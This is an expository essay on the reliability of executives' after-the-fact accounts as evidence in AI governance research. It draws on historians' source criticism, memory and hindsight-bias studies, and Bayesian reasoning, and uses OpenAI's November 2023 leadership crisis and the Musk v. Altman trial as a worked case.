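# How Reliable Are Executives' Retrospective Accounts as Evidence in AI Governance Research?

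## Executive retrospectives and the records they are compared with

An executive retrospective is a leader's account of past decisions by their organisation. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and other institutions direct the development of artificial intelligence, use these accounts because they often need to know why a company did something, such as why it held a model back, why it changed its legal structure or why its board removed a chief executive. Few people saw those decisions from the inside, and most of them have money, a reputation or a lawsuit at stake. Researchers therefore compare their accounts with emails, board statements, court filings and press reports, and these sources often conflict.

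Conflicting accounts of OpenAI's early years were central to a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company, which makes ChatGPT, had sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning what he described as a shared vision of OpenAI as a nonprofit. They replied that nobody had promised to keep it one forever. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), whose reporter had seen no decisive document after two weeks. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Three weeks of testimony therefore produced no finding about whose account was right.

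### Later accounts and records from the time

A retrospective account is a participant's description of past events, given after learning how they turned out. A contemporaneous record is a document made while the events were under way, such as an email, a set of minutes, a text message or a diary entry. The difference is knowledge of the outcome, so an account can be retrospective even if it is given only days later. OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he had agreed terms for his return by the following Tuesday night. On the Monday in between, CBS News' *Microsoft hires Sam Altman 3 days after OpenAI fired him as CEO* reported that he was joining Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to lead a new research team. On 29 November, Altman was chief executive again, and in a message that OpenAI published he thanked Microsoft for having been ready to welcome everyone "if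 we couldn't achieve our primary goal". He may have seen the Microsoft job as a fallback at the time, but he wrote this after reaching the goal, and he would have had reason to call the job a fallback even if he hadn't seen it that way. His post that Monday, "we are all going to work together some way or other" (quoted in CNN, 2023), fits either possibility.

The form of an executive's retrospective account affects what a researcher gets from it. A memoir takes months to draft, and an editor and a lawyer usually review it. A blog post is shorter but just as deliberate, and the company's communications staff may have written some of it. On a podcast, the executive talks more loosely, to a host who seldom has the documents available. In a press interview, the journalist chooses which quotations to publish. Witnesses in court testify under oath and answer hostile questions, though their lawyers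 will have prepared them. A private remark to a researcher may be the frankest account, but it is the hardest for others to check.

One person can supply both a record and a later account of the same matter. At the 2026 trial, Brockman was asked about his old journal entries and defended them as expressions of frustration rather than a concrete plan, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Musk's attorney asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation. The explanation is a retrospective account of a contemporaneous record, and Brockman had a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. Yet nobody is better placed to know what he meant when he wrote the entries, so researchers who have the journal still need to weigh his recollection.

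Management researchers and historians tend to prefer different evidence. *Research Strategies for Organizational History* (Rowlinson, Hassard and Decker) describes management researchers who prefer interviews, which they can design and repeat, and who use company archives as background. Historians treat an interview years after the event as testimony and prefer papers that people produced in the ordinary course of work. In *Rethinking history and memory in organization studies* (Decker, Hassard and Rowlinson, 2020), the same three scholars explain the difference by distinguishing history from memory. History takes the past as finished and reconstructs it from the traces that remain, while memory carries the past into the present, where current concerns reshape it. On that view, a chief executive's account in 2026 of a decision in 2019 is partly evidence of the executive's concerns in 2026.

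Archives have faults too. Rowlinson and colleagues relay the usual complaints: organisations differ in what they keep, leaders' papers outnumber everyone else's, and minutes may omit the discussion around a decision. Researchers studying AI labs mostly face a simpler problem, which is that the labs keep their minutes private while their executives often speak in public.

### What to ask of a source

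Source criticism is the historian's procedure for establishing what a source is, where its content came from and how far to believe it on a given point. In their classic manual, *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) begin from distrust, because an author may have lied about what he believed or been mistaken about what happened. They treat any statement as at best a presumption until the historian finds a special reason to accept it.

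Langlois and Seignobos's second rule, which matters more for day-to-day research, is to judge each statement in a document separately rather than class whole sources as good or bad. An author may get one statement right and the next wrong. Even a single sentence may contain several claims. In a record of a sale, the historian checks the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price one by one. CNN's article on Altman's firing opens by placing the event on "Friday night", but its detailed chronology puts the call at around 3 p.m. Eastern time. A researcher can reject the opening's timing and still use the hour-by-hour account. An executive's account may likewise be reliable on who attended a meeting but unreliable on why it went as it did.

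Knowing that a document is genuine also does not help much. Langlois and Seignobos point out that "authentic" refers only to a document's origin. A genuine email can contain a false statement. They are especially wary of formal reports, because the rules for writing them push people to record that everything happened as it should have. A reader may infer from a signature on a report that the signer agreed to it, but not that he was present.

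So a researcher has to ask who made the source, when and for whom, and how its author knew what it reports. Utrecht University's *History Research Guide* still gives students similar questions about an author's competence, motives and purpose.

Asking who made a statement means asking about the speaker's interest, or what they stand to gain or lose if others believe them. Langlois and Seignobos caution that the interest that counts is the one the author thought he had, which may differ from the one we would have had in his place. They also caution that people shade the truth to benefit a group. An executive may be protecting investors or colleagues, and a director or former employee may be protecting a cause. Vanity affects all of them, so Langlois and Seignobos distrust any statement that gives its author a leading part in great affairs. Vanity complicates even the statement against interest,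 a claim that harms the speaker, who would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Charles IX of France boasted, falsely according to Langlois and Seignobos, of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants in 1572. A reader who did not know he was proud of it would take the boast for a confession. An AI executive who admits to having built something frighteningly powerful may likewise be boasting.

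Dates need checking as well. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), a timeline of Altman's firing and return, is dated 22 November but has entries for 29 November, so someone kept editing it after that date. The intended audience also matters, because some statements are purely conventional. When OpenAI's directors announced Altman's removal, they wrote that they were grateful for his contributions, but this was a convention and should not be read as evidence of their feelings. Tone is not a reliable sign of sincerity either. Langlois and Seignobos call the "accent of sincerity" an illusion, since a practised liar may speak with more conviction than a hesitant person telling the truth, and they give no credit for vivid detail. This matters for podcasts, where listeners have little except the voice to go on.

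How the speaker knew is a question of provenance, the chain by which a claim reached the source that states it. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, the medieval historian Marc Bloch imagines a general describing a battle he has just won. The general planned the battle and watched most of it, but he must still rely on his lieutenants for several of the essential episodes. A chief executive who explains what the safety team found also relies on other people's reports. Bloch had also seen a message change as it passed from one person to the next. One night at the front, soldiers passed a warning down the line that there were shell holes on the left. The last man heard an instruction to go left, took a step that way and fell.

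A single post can mix first-hand and second-hand claims. On the evening Altman was fired, Brockman published an account with clock times, which Axios reprinted in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). Brockman took part in the call about his own removal from the board. By his own account, he was the only director not on the call in which Altman was fired, so his description of that call was second-hand, presumably from Altman, who reposted the account.

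Bloch distinguished voluntary testimony from involuntary testimony, which reveals things people did not mean to record for others. Herodotus, who wrote so that people would remember great deeds, and Marshal Joffre, the French commander in the First World War, who wrote his memoirs for the public, left voluntary testimony. The merchants of medieval Lucca left involuntary testimony in their letters, which they wrote to do business. Bloch observed that historians increasingly rely on such "witnesses in spite of themselves". He acknowledged that involuntary evidence also contains errors and lies, but argued that nobody designed them to deceive posterity.

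A company's minutes and personnel files are mostly involuntary evidence, and Rowlinson and colleagues contrast them with annual reports and in-house magazines, which tell a story. An AI lab also leaves launch calendars, test logs and chat messages. These are less clearly involuntary than a merchant's letters, because executives today know that a lawsuit may bring any message into court. They were also written for readers at the time. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from the days after Altman's firing, disclosed at the trial, in which he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. Mira Murati, whom the board had named to replace him, answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange is strong evidence of what Murati told Altman, but it does not show whether she put it the same way to the directors.

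Voluntary testimony can also provide unintended evidence. *Unintentional Revelations* (Ginzburg, 2016), a lecture on Bloch's idea, singles out the practice of reading memoirs against their authors' intentions. Bloch's example was the Duke of Saint-Simon, whose memoirs of Louis XIV's court are often wrong about events but reveal a great deal about how a great nobleman thought. Similarly, an executive's interview may be a good guide to which explanation the company preferred in the year of the interview, even if it is unreliable about a decision made in 2019.

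Langlois and Seignobos concluded that source criticism yields only probabilities, and that a historian needs several independent observations before asserting anything outright. Sources are independent when their errors do not come from a common informant, document or agreed story. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Historical Sources*, Kipping, Wadhwani and Bucheli (2014) recommend that management researchers combine source criticism with triangulation, which means checking a claim against sources of different kinds and with different interests. Bloch wrote in *The Historian's Craft* that every serious history should include some pages under a heading like "How can I know what I am about to say?"

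### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the chief executive of an AI lab says, two years after the fact, "We put off the spring release because we were worried that the model could help someone build a weapon, and holding back is what won us the government's trust." The sentence is invented, but executives often say similar things. It contains claims about what happened, what people believed, why they acted and what caused a later outcome.

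A launch calendar, a notice to customers or an email moving the date would establish that a company postponed a launch. Falsely claiming a postponement would be risky, because hundreds of employees would know better. The word "postponed" is accurate only if the company had set a date.

The belief to check is the worry, and the evidence for it has to date from before the release decision. It could be test results, messages between managers, or a request for advice from weapons experts. In principle, the chief executive knows better than anyone what he thought at the time. But his sentence uses "we", and he depends on what his colleagues told him about their own views. Some may have been alarmed and others indifferent.

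An executive's sincere worry about safety does not prove that the worry caused a launch delay. If alarming test results arrived in January but the company kept its launch date until March, a week after running short of computer chips, the worry and the delay would both be real, but the stated motive would be doubtful. To test the motive, a researcher needs to know who made the decision, what other options they had, what changed just beforehand, and whether the same worry ever stopped a launch that was otherwise ready. A memo giving safety as the reason helps, though managers sometimes write such memos just to have that reason on record.

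The chief executive is worst placed to judge the outcome, because whether officials came to trust the company, and whether the delay was the reason, depends on what happened inside a government. The useful evidence is officials' own papers and interviews, along with a comparison showing whether they trusted rival labs that had delayed nothing. Company documents, however early or candid, can show only what the company believed officials thought.

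### OpenAI in November 2023

The main events of Altman's dismissal are easy to establish, because many people saw them and reporters logged them by the hour. The motives are still in dispute. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 so that it could raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. OpenAI (2023) stated on the day of the firing that most directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. The people who matter most are these:

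| Person | On the morning of 17 November | After 29 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | President, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Off the board, role at OpenAI under discussion |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director; chief executive of Quora | Director |
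| Helen Toner | Director; researcher at Georgetown University | Off the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Director; scientist at the RAND Corporation | Off the board |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Chief technology officer |
| Bret Taylor | No role; former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Chair of the board |
| Larry Summers | No role; former US Treasury secretary | Director |

Times are Pacific.

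- Thursday 16 November: Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon the next day. Murati learned that night of the plan to remove him.
- Friday 17 November: At about noon Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that the board was firing him. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 and sent him a link at 12:23 for a second call, on which Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but would keep his job. At around 12:30 OpenAI announced the change, with Murati as interim chief executive. Microsoft had about a minute's notice, Axios reported. Brockman resigned that evening.
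- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent a memo to staff about the reasons for the firing. Reports emerged that the board was considering asking Altman back.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on a guest badge to negotiate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly mediated. The talks failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, formerly head of the streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which is why some accounts date the offer to the 19th and others to the 20th.
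- Monday 20 November: Sutskever posted that he regretted his part in the board's actions. By the end of the day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).
- Tuesday 21 November: Just after 10 p.m. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. It was already Wednesday on the US East Coast, where Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, had the news at 1:51 a.m., so some accounts give the 22nd.
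- Wednesday 29 November: Altman formally returned as chief executive, under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Taylor said that a committee of the board would oversee a review of what had happened.
- Friday 8 December: Taylor announced that he and Summers, who made up the committee, had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, to conduct it.

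## How honest executives misremember their own decisions

Many of the people in that chronology have since described the same days again in posts, interviews and sworn testimony, and their descriptions do not always agree. One of them may be lying, but a person who believes she is telling the truth can also be wrong about who proposed something, on which day, and what she thought of it. Researchers easily miss this kind of error because the speaker volunteers details and sounds sincere. When psychologists have checked recollections against records, the recollections have tended to shift towards what the speaker learned later, and often towards giving the speaker a larger role.

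### Reconstruction and hindsight

People remember an event by rebuilding it from the fragments they kept, their general idea of how such events go, and what they have learned since. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued this in 1932, after asking English readers to retell a Native American folk tale at longer and longer intervals. They turned the canoes into boats and dropped or explained away the ghosts, though they were trying to be accurate.

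Retelling can change the memory further. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, had participants read a story, write a slanted letter about one of its characters, and later try to recall the original. Both their memories and their mistakes were slanted the same way as their letters. This happened even when the letters contained few specifics, so rehearsing the favoured facts can't fully explain the bias. Tversky and Marsh also describe an experiment in which researchers asked people, just after an event, either about their thoughts and feelings or about what they had seen and heard. The people asked about their thoughts and feelings later recalled fewer objective details. An executive who has explained the same decision to investors, staff and podcast hosts has had many chances to distort the memory in both ways before a researcher interviews them.

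Knowing the outcome distorts memories of uncertainty in particular. Psychologists call this hindsight bias: once people know what happened, they overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how probable each of four endings was, judging by the passage. One group heard nothing about the outcome. He told each of the other four groups that a different ending had occurred, so at least three of those groups had false information. Their average answers, in percent, were:

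| Ending | Group told no outcome | Group told this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 | 57 |
| Gurkha victory | 21 | 38 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 | 48 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 | 27 |

The students also gave more weight to the facts in the passage that fitted the ending they had heard. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told participants an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave that outcome too high a probability. So asking an executive to "put aside what you know now" is unlikely to help much.

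Fischhoff's first study concerned other people's history, but with Ruth Beyth he tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Israeli students estimated how likely various results were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the visits, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to remember or reconstruct those estimates. The students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Few seemed to think that any outcome had surprised them much.

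A researcher should therefore discount "we knew this would be big" unless a document from the time supports it. A memory of having been surprised deserves more credit, because hindsight tends to erase surprise. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of sworn questioning before trial, Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. Within three days, nearly all of them had threatened to leave. Still, surprise can serve as an excuse, since a decision looks less careless if nobody foresaw the consequences.

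### Chief executives on their own strategy

Executives remembering their own companies are in a very different position from students guessing about Nepal. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, tested executives directly. Chief executives reported their firms' current strategies, and two years later they recalled what those strategies had been. Golden had validated the first reports, and 58 percent of the later recollections disagreed with them.

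Two years is also roughly the interval between Altman's firing and Sutskever's deposition. Chief executives usually set strategy, so they should find it easy to recall. These executives were answering a researcher's questions, not a court's or a newspaper's, though Golden left open whether they had forgotten or were casting the past in a better light. He also found that the errors appeared to be systematic. Random errors would tend to cancel out across thirty interviews, but systematic errors would remain, and the number of interviews would make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

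How bad 58 percent is depends on how often a guess would contradict the record. Research on strategy has often used a scheme by Raymond Miles and Charles Snow that sorts firms into four types: defenders, which protect a narrow market; prospectors, which look for new markets; analysers, which do some of each; and reactors, which have no consistent approach. If the four types were equally common, an executive picking one at random would contradict the record 75 percent of the time, and Golden's executives then did better than chance, though by less than one would hope.

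Five years later Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined his study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure that generates them is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives the same answer when nothing has changed, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to. A vague questionnaire can produce disagreement even when no one's memory has failed.

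Questionnaire error alone can produce much of this disagreement. Suppose that executives choose among four descriptions, that they pick the right one with probability *p*, and that their errors fall evenly on the other three. Two answers about the same year then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3. If *p* is 0.75, the answers disagree about 42 percent of the time, even though nobody has forgotten anything. The questionnaire alone would account for all of Golden's 58 percent disagreement only if *p* were about 0.61, which would make it a poor questionnaire.

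But Golden had validated the earlier reports. If nearly all of them were correct, the errors must be in the later recollections, only about 42 percent of which were right. In *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, Golden (1997) replied that his critics had not fully represented important aspects of his research and had compared it inappropriately with other studies. He added that researchers had not stopped using retrospective data, as his critics had feared they would, but had perhaps become more careful with it.

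Much of this dispute would shrink if researchers knew how often executives contradict themselves when asked about the current year twice in the same week. That rate would show how much disagreement comes from the questionnaire, and only disagreement beyond it could be attributed to memory. The kind of question matters too. To answer "Were you a prospector or an analyser in 1990?", an executive has to sum up hundreds of decisions under a label, and their idea of the label may have shifted since. "Did you open the Denver plant before or after the merger?" is about events that leave records. Golden's result is strong evidence against taking executives' later characterisations of their firms at face value, but much weaker evidence about whether they remember a factory opening.

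The labels that matter in AI governance are often broad. "We were always a safety-first company" and "the board had lost confidence in him" each compress many events into a phrase chosen afterwards. Researchers learn more by asking which launch the company stopped, who objected and in which meeting.

In *Retrospective Reports of Strategic-Level Managers* (1985), George Huber and Daniel Power listed four reasons why a manager may give wrong information: a motive to mislead, the ordinary limits of perception and memory, ignorance of the facts, and a badly designed question. Only the first involves bad faith. For the others, they recommended finding the person who knows most about the specific issue, who is not always the most senior, and questioning more than one informant where possible. They also advised asking soon after the event, testing questions in advance, and wording them in terms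 the manager uses. Promising confidentiality helps reduce the motive to mislead, but later readers then cannot tell who was speaking. The advice about timing is the hardest to follow for AI labs, because confidentiality agreements and lawsuits often keep people quiet for years.

### Credit and blame in letters to shareholders

When executives explain why things went well or badly, they may also make self-serving attributions, crediting their own actions for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. In the early 1980s, three groups of researchers looked for this pattern in the letters to shareholders in company annual reports. Coders marked passages that gave a reason for a result, so the researchers could compare how often good and bad results were attributed to internal and external causes. "Our new pricing lifted sales" would count as an internal cause of a good result, and "the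 strong dollar cut our earnings" as an external cause of a bad one.

James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, coded the causes given for company results in 181 letters from 1972, a good year for the American economy, and 1974, a bad one. The letters cited external, temporary and uncontrollable causes more for bad results than for good ones. Barry Staw, Pamela McKechnie and Sheila Puffer (1983), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance*, found a similar pattern in the letters of 81 corporations. Share prices also tended to improve afterwards at companies whose letters showed this pattern, which suggests that investors may have believed the explanations.

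Gerald Salancik and James Meindl (1984) studied 18 years of shareholder letters from 18 companies in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*. Managers of companies with unstable results had the least control over events, yet they were more likely than managers of stable companies to claim responsibility for both good and bad results. Salancik and Meindl argued that blaming the weather or the economy would have made these managers look helpless, while accepting blame implied that they were in charge and could fix the problem. Researchers therefore have less reason to treat an AI executive's "that delay was my mistake" as a statement against interest, because it can also reassure investors that someone is in control.

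Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that people can produce the same pattern without any wish to look good, so it doesn't prove that executives were managing their image. Managers intend to succeed and plan for it. When success arrives roughly as planned, they have some reason to connect it with the plan, and when they fail, they have reason to look for something they had not planned for. If this explains a letter, the letter reports what its author believes and is fair evidence of the theory on which the company was acting. Staw and his colleagues reported some evidence of image management, since officers of companies with self-congratulatory letters appeared to be selling their own shares. The best way to tell which explanation fits a given company would be to compare its letter with planning papers from the same months.

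A letter to shareholders is a weak test of memory because staff often draft it, lawyers review it, and it usually covers only the previous year. But on either reading, whether or not the writer is sincere, the claim that "our strategy produced this growth" is poor evidence that the strategy caused the growth.

### John Dean and the White House tapes

Ideally, a researcher testing someone's memory of a meeting would have a recording that the participant did not know about. Such recordings exist for John Dean, the White House counsel who testified to the Senate's Watergate committee in June 1973. Dean had worked to conceal the White House's part in the burglary of the Democratic National Committee's offices a year earlier. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings, which he had reconstructed without notes or a diary, using newspaper clippings to recall what he was doing at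 the time. The committee then learned that President Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's account of two of these conversations with the transcripts.

On 15 September 1972 a grand jury indicted seven men for the Watergate burglary but nobody higher up, and Nixon called Dean in. Dean testified that Nixon opened by saying that Bob Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him posted on Dean's work, that Dean had done a good job, and that he was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean said he had declined the credit and warned that the matter might one day unravel. According to Neisser, hardly a word of this was true. Nixon did not open with praise, and Dean told him that nothing was "going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in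 the leaks", but Dean did not remember it.

Neisser did not think Dean was lying, because the real conversation incriminated Nixon just as badly. He thought Dean had described the meeting as it should have been, with a grateful president and a counsel wise enough to warn him.

Cross-examination did not expose the problem. When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first retreated to phrases such as "there was a reference to the fact". Baker persisted, and Dean eventually offered a sentence he called "close to the exact language". Dean also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", but that word is not in the transcript. Neisser suspected that the questioning made Dean more credible. Modern depositions may carry the same risk, since a lawyer who keeps asking for precise words may simply cause the witness to produce some.

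Dean remembered his private meeting with Nixon on 21 March 1973 much better. He had prepared the talk, which laid out the whole affair, and did most of the speaking, and his testimony gave the gist of the first hour accurately. He also remembered warning of a "cancer" on the presidency, a metaphor he had picked up from a colleague the day before and used several times in the meeting. But he told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president if nobody removed it, and the transcript has no such warning.

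Haldeman joined the 21 March meeting after about an hour, and Dean forgot almost everything that followed. He did remember Nixon saying repeatedly that he could find a million dollars for the burglars' blackmail, but he placed the remarks in a meeting on 13 March. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it, a sentence Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote as an example of how detailed his testimony was. The gesture may be real, but the transcript for 13 March has no such remark. The eight-day error was serious because Nixon publicly maintained that he had learned the important facts on 21 March. Questions about AI labs often depend on timing too, such as whether a board knew of a problem before it approved a release, and a sincere witness who remembers the right remark but the wrong date can reverse the answer.

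Dean was nevertheless right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it and was willing to pay for it. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories of this kind, in which what feels like one episode stands for a series of similar ones. Dean remembered what Nixon often said and what he himself had rehearsed, and he turned these into scenes. In *Autobiographical misremembering: John Dean is not alone*, Belli, Schuman and Jackson (1997) asked survey respondents about public events and names going back to the 1930s, and found errors that reflected reconstruction around a theme.

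Researchers can be too reassured by Dean's case. Neisser had only two conversations with apparently unedited transcripts, and he chose a witness whom the Watergate trials had already vindicated. He also guessed that Dean's ambition had made the distortion worse than it would be in most people. More important, we know that Dean had the pattern right because tapes and convictions confirm it. A witness with a mistaken view of a colleague could construct equally vivid scenes to fit it. When the details of an account prove wrong, the pattern therefore needs its own evidence, preferably from people who saw different instances of it.

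### The call between OpenAI's directors and Anthropic

A disputed event in November 2023 illustrates these errors in a case where no recording is available. Over the weekend after Altman's firing, OpenAI's remaining directors talked with the leaders of Anthropic about merging the two companies. Anthropic is a rival lab whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked at OpenAI.

When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about this on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered a call in which Toner told the other directors about the proposal, and then a call with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic. He first agreed that the approach came on Saturday 18 November, then said it was Saturday or Sunday and certainly not Monday. He recalled Anthropic's leaders expressing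 excitement and practical concerns. He said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea. He described the other directors as "a lot more supportive", then softened this to say that none of them was unsupportive. When asked who was most supportive, he said he recalled that it was Toner.

After the transcript came out, Toner posted a correction, which Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes. She wrote that she was not the one who made the call happen, and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that directors other than him had supported a merger. The same article wrongly reports that Sutskever identified Toner as having suggested the merger, when he said he did not know which side made contact. This error makes the two accounts seem further apart than they are.

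The accounts still conflict. In both of Sutskever's versions Toner was Anthropic's point of contact, and her correction is hard to reconcile with the version in which she started the conversation. If Anthropic contacted her, or if another director set up the call and she only told the others about it, Sutskever could honestly have come to remember her as its source. He would have mistaken the person who delivered the news for the person behind it, much as Dean remembered Nixon bringing up J. Edgar Hoover when Dean had done so himself.

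The disagreement about support differs in kind, because "supportive" is a judgement about other people's attitudes. Sutskever was strongly opposed, and to him a director who merely wanted to hear Anthropic out may have seemed to be in favour. Toner's later testimony at the 2026 trial is consistent with this. She called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as quoted in AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a repost of a report in The Verge. One person could sincerely describe that attitude as support and another as keeping an option open. But this reading may be too charitable. Either of them may have misremembered, and both had reasons to care how the episode looked, as Toner's critics had accused her of favouring Anthropic and Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI.

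Press reports from the time favour an approach from OpenAI's side over one from Anthropic's. The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge, who said OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter, who gave the same account and added that Amodei had declined both offers. Both reports appeared within days of the event, before two years of retelling could affect them. However, their sources were anonymous and may have overlapped, and neither report names the director who made the approach.

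The call almost certainly took place and was about a merger. Sutskever was on it, Toner took it for granted in her correction, and reporters had described an approach within days. OpenAI's board probably made the first approach. Sutskever's account is weak evidence that Toner personally did so, because he was unsure and she denied it. How far each director favoured the idea remains open, and asking them again in 2026 would mostly produce more labels for their attitudes. Calendar invitations, phone logs or the messages arranging the call would show who set it up. The useful evidence of the directors' attitudes would be whatever they wrote to each other that weekend, before they knew that Altman was coming back.

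## When a self-serving account still carries information

Sutskever and Toner may both have described the Anthropic call honestly, but each also stood to gain if readers accepted their version. The same goes for everyone else who took part in Altman's dismissal. A common response is to disregard any account from a person with a stake in it. If researchers did this evenly they would have no witnesses left, because the directors, executives, investors and litigants all had one. The case for doing so usually runs like this:

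1. The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
2. A person who gains from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
3. A claim that the speaker would make either way tells us nothing.
4. So we should ignore it.

A claim tells us nothing if the speaker would be equally likely to make it whether or not it was true. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics paper on how people interpret information, calls such a signal neutral and shows that it leaves every prior belief unchanged. Speakers usually gain from being believed, but honest speakers do too, just as an innocent defendant has as much reason as a guilty one to plead not guilty.

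Executives who benefit from a claim are still usually somewhat more likely to make it when it is true. Colleagues may contradict a lie, a court may obtain emails that expose it, and some people dislike lying. The size of this difference depends on the claim, so an executive's interest can't determine how much weight a whole account deserves.

Ignoring a self-serving claim means keeping whatever belief one had before hearing it. Some readers go further and treat the claim as probably false, but lowering that belief makes sense only if the speaker would be more likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true. This does happen, for example when a company denies a fault nobody had mentioned, because it may well have found one.

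### Weighing a claim by its likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight a claim deserves. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Odds convert back to a probability when divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 3 mean a probability of 3/4.

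Suppose a lab postponed a launch, and a researcher thinks there is a 0.50 probability that safety was the main reason. The chief executive then says it was. He would very probably say this if it were true (0.95, say), but he would probably also say it if it were false (0.8), because it makes the company look good. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so his statement raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.54.

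Now suppose the odds are even that a shortage of computer chips was the main reason, and the chief executive says that it was and that safety had little to do with it. Few executives would volunteer this even if it were true (0.3), but hardly any would if it were false (0.03). The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.91. Such an admission is strong evidence, even though executives seldom make one, because they are ten times as likely to make it when it is true.

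The same numbers also show what to conclude if the executive does not make the claim:

| What the researcher observes | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive makes the flattering claim | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| Executive does not make the flattering claim | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Executive makes the costly admission | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.91 |
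| Executive does not make the costly admission | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

A researcher learns more from a chief executive who discusses the delay at length without mentioning safety than from one who attributes it entirely to safety.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI executives. The hardest to estimate is the probability that the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. If that were 0.1 for the admission instead of 0.03, the ratio would be 3 and the belief would rise only to 0.75. The result also depends on the starting belief. With the original 0.03, a researcher who first gave the chip shortage a probability of 0.1 would end at 0.53 after the admission.

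Repeating a flattering claim adds almost no evidence, because an executive who has settled on an explanation will repeat it whether or not it is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for each interview after the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.19 for each of ten interviews would wrongly raise the researcher's probability to 0.85.

### Claims that cost the speaker something

American courts rely on similar reasoning. They generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but they make an exception for statements against interest. The federal rule, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Evidence Mock Class Reading* reprints, covers a statement that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it went so strongly against their financial interests or exposed them to liability. A New Jersey Courts report quotes the federal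 drafting committee's assumption that people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

The rule concerns what the speaker believed, so it guards against lies but not against honest errors of memory. It also depends on the statement's risk to the speaker "when made". An executive who admits a mistake while the board is deciding whether to dismiss him risks far more than one who admits it a year later, when his job is secure.

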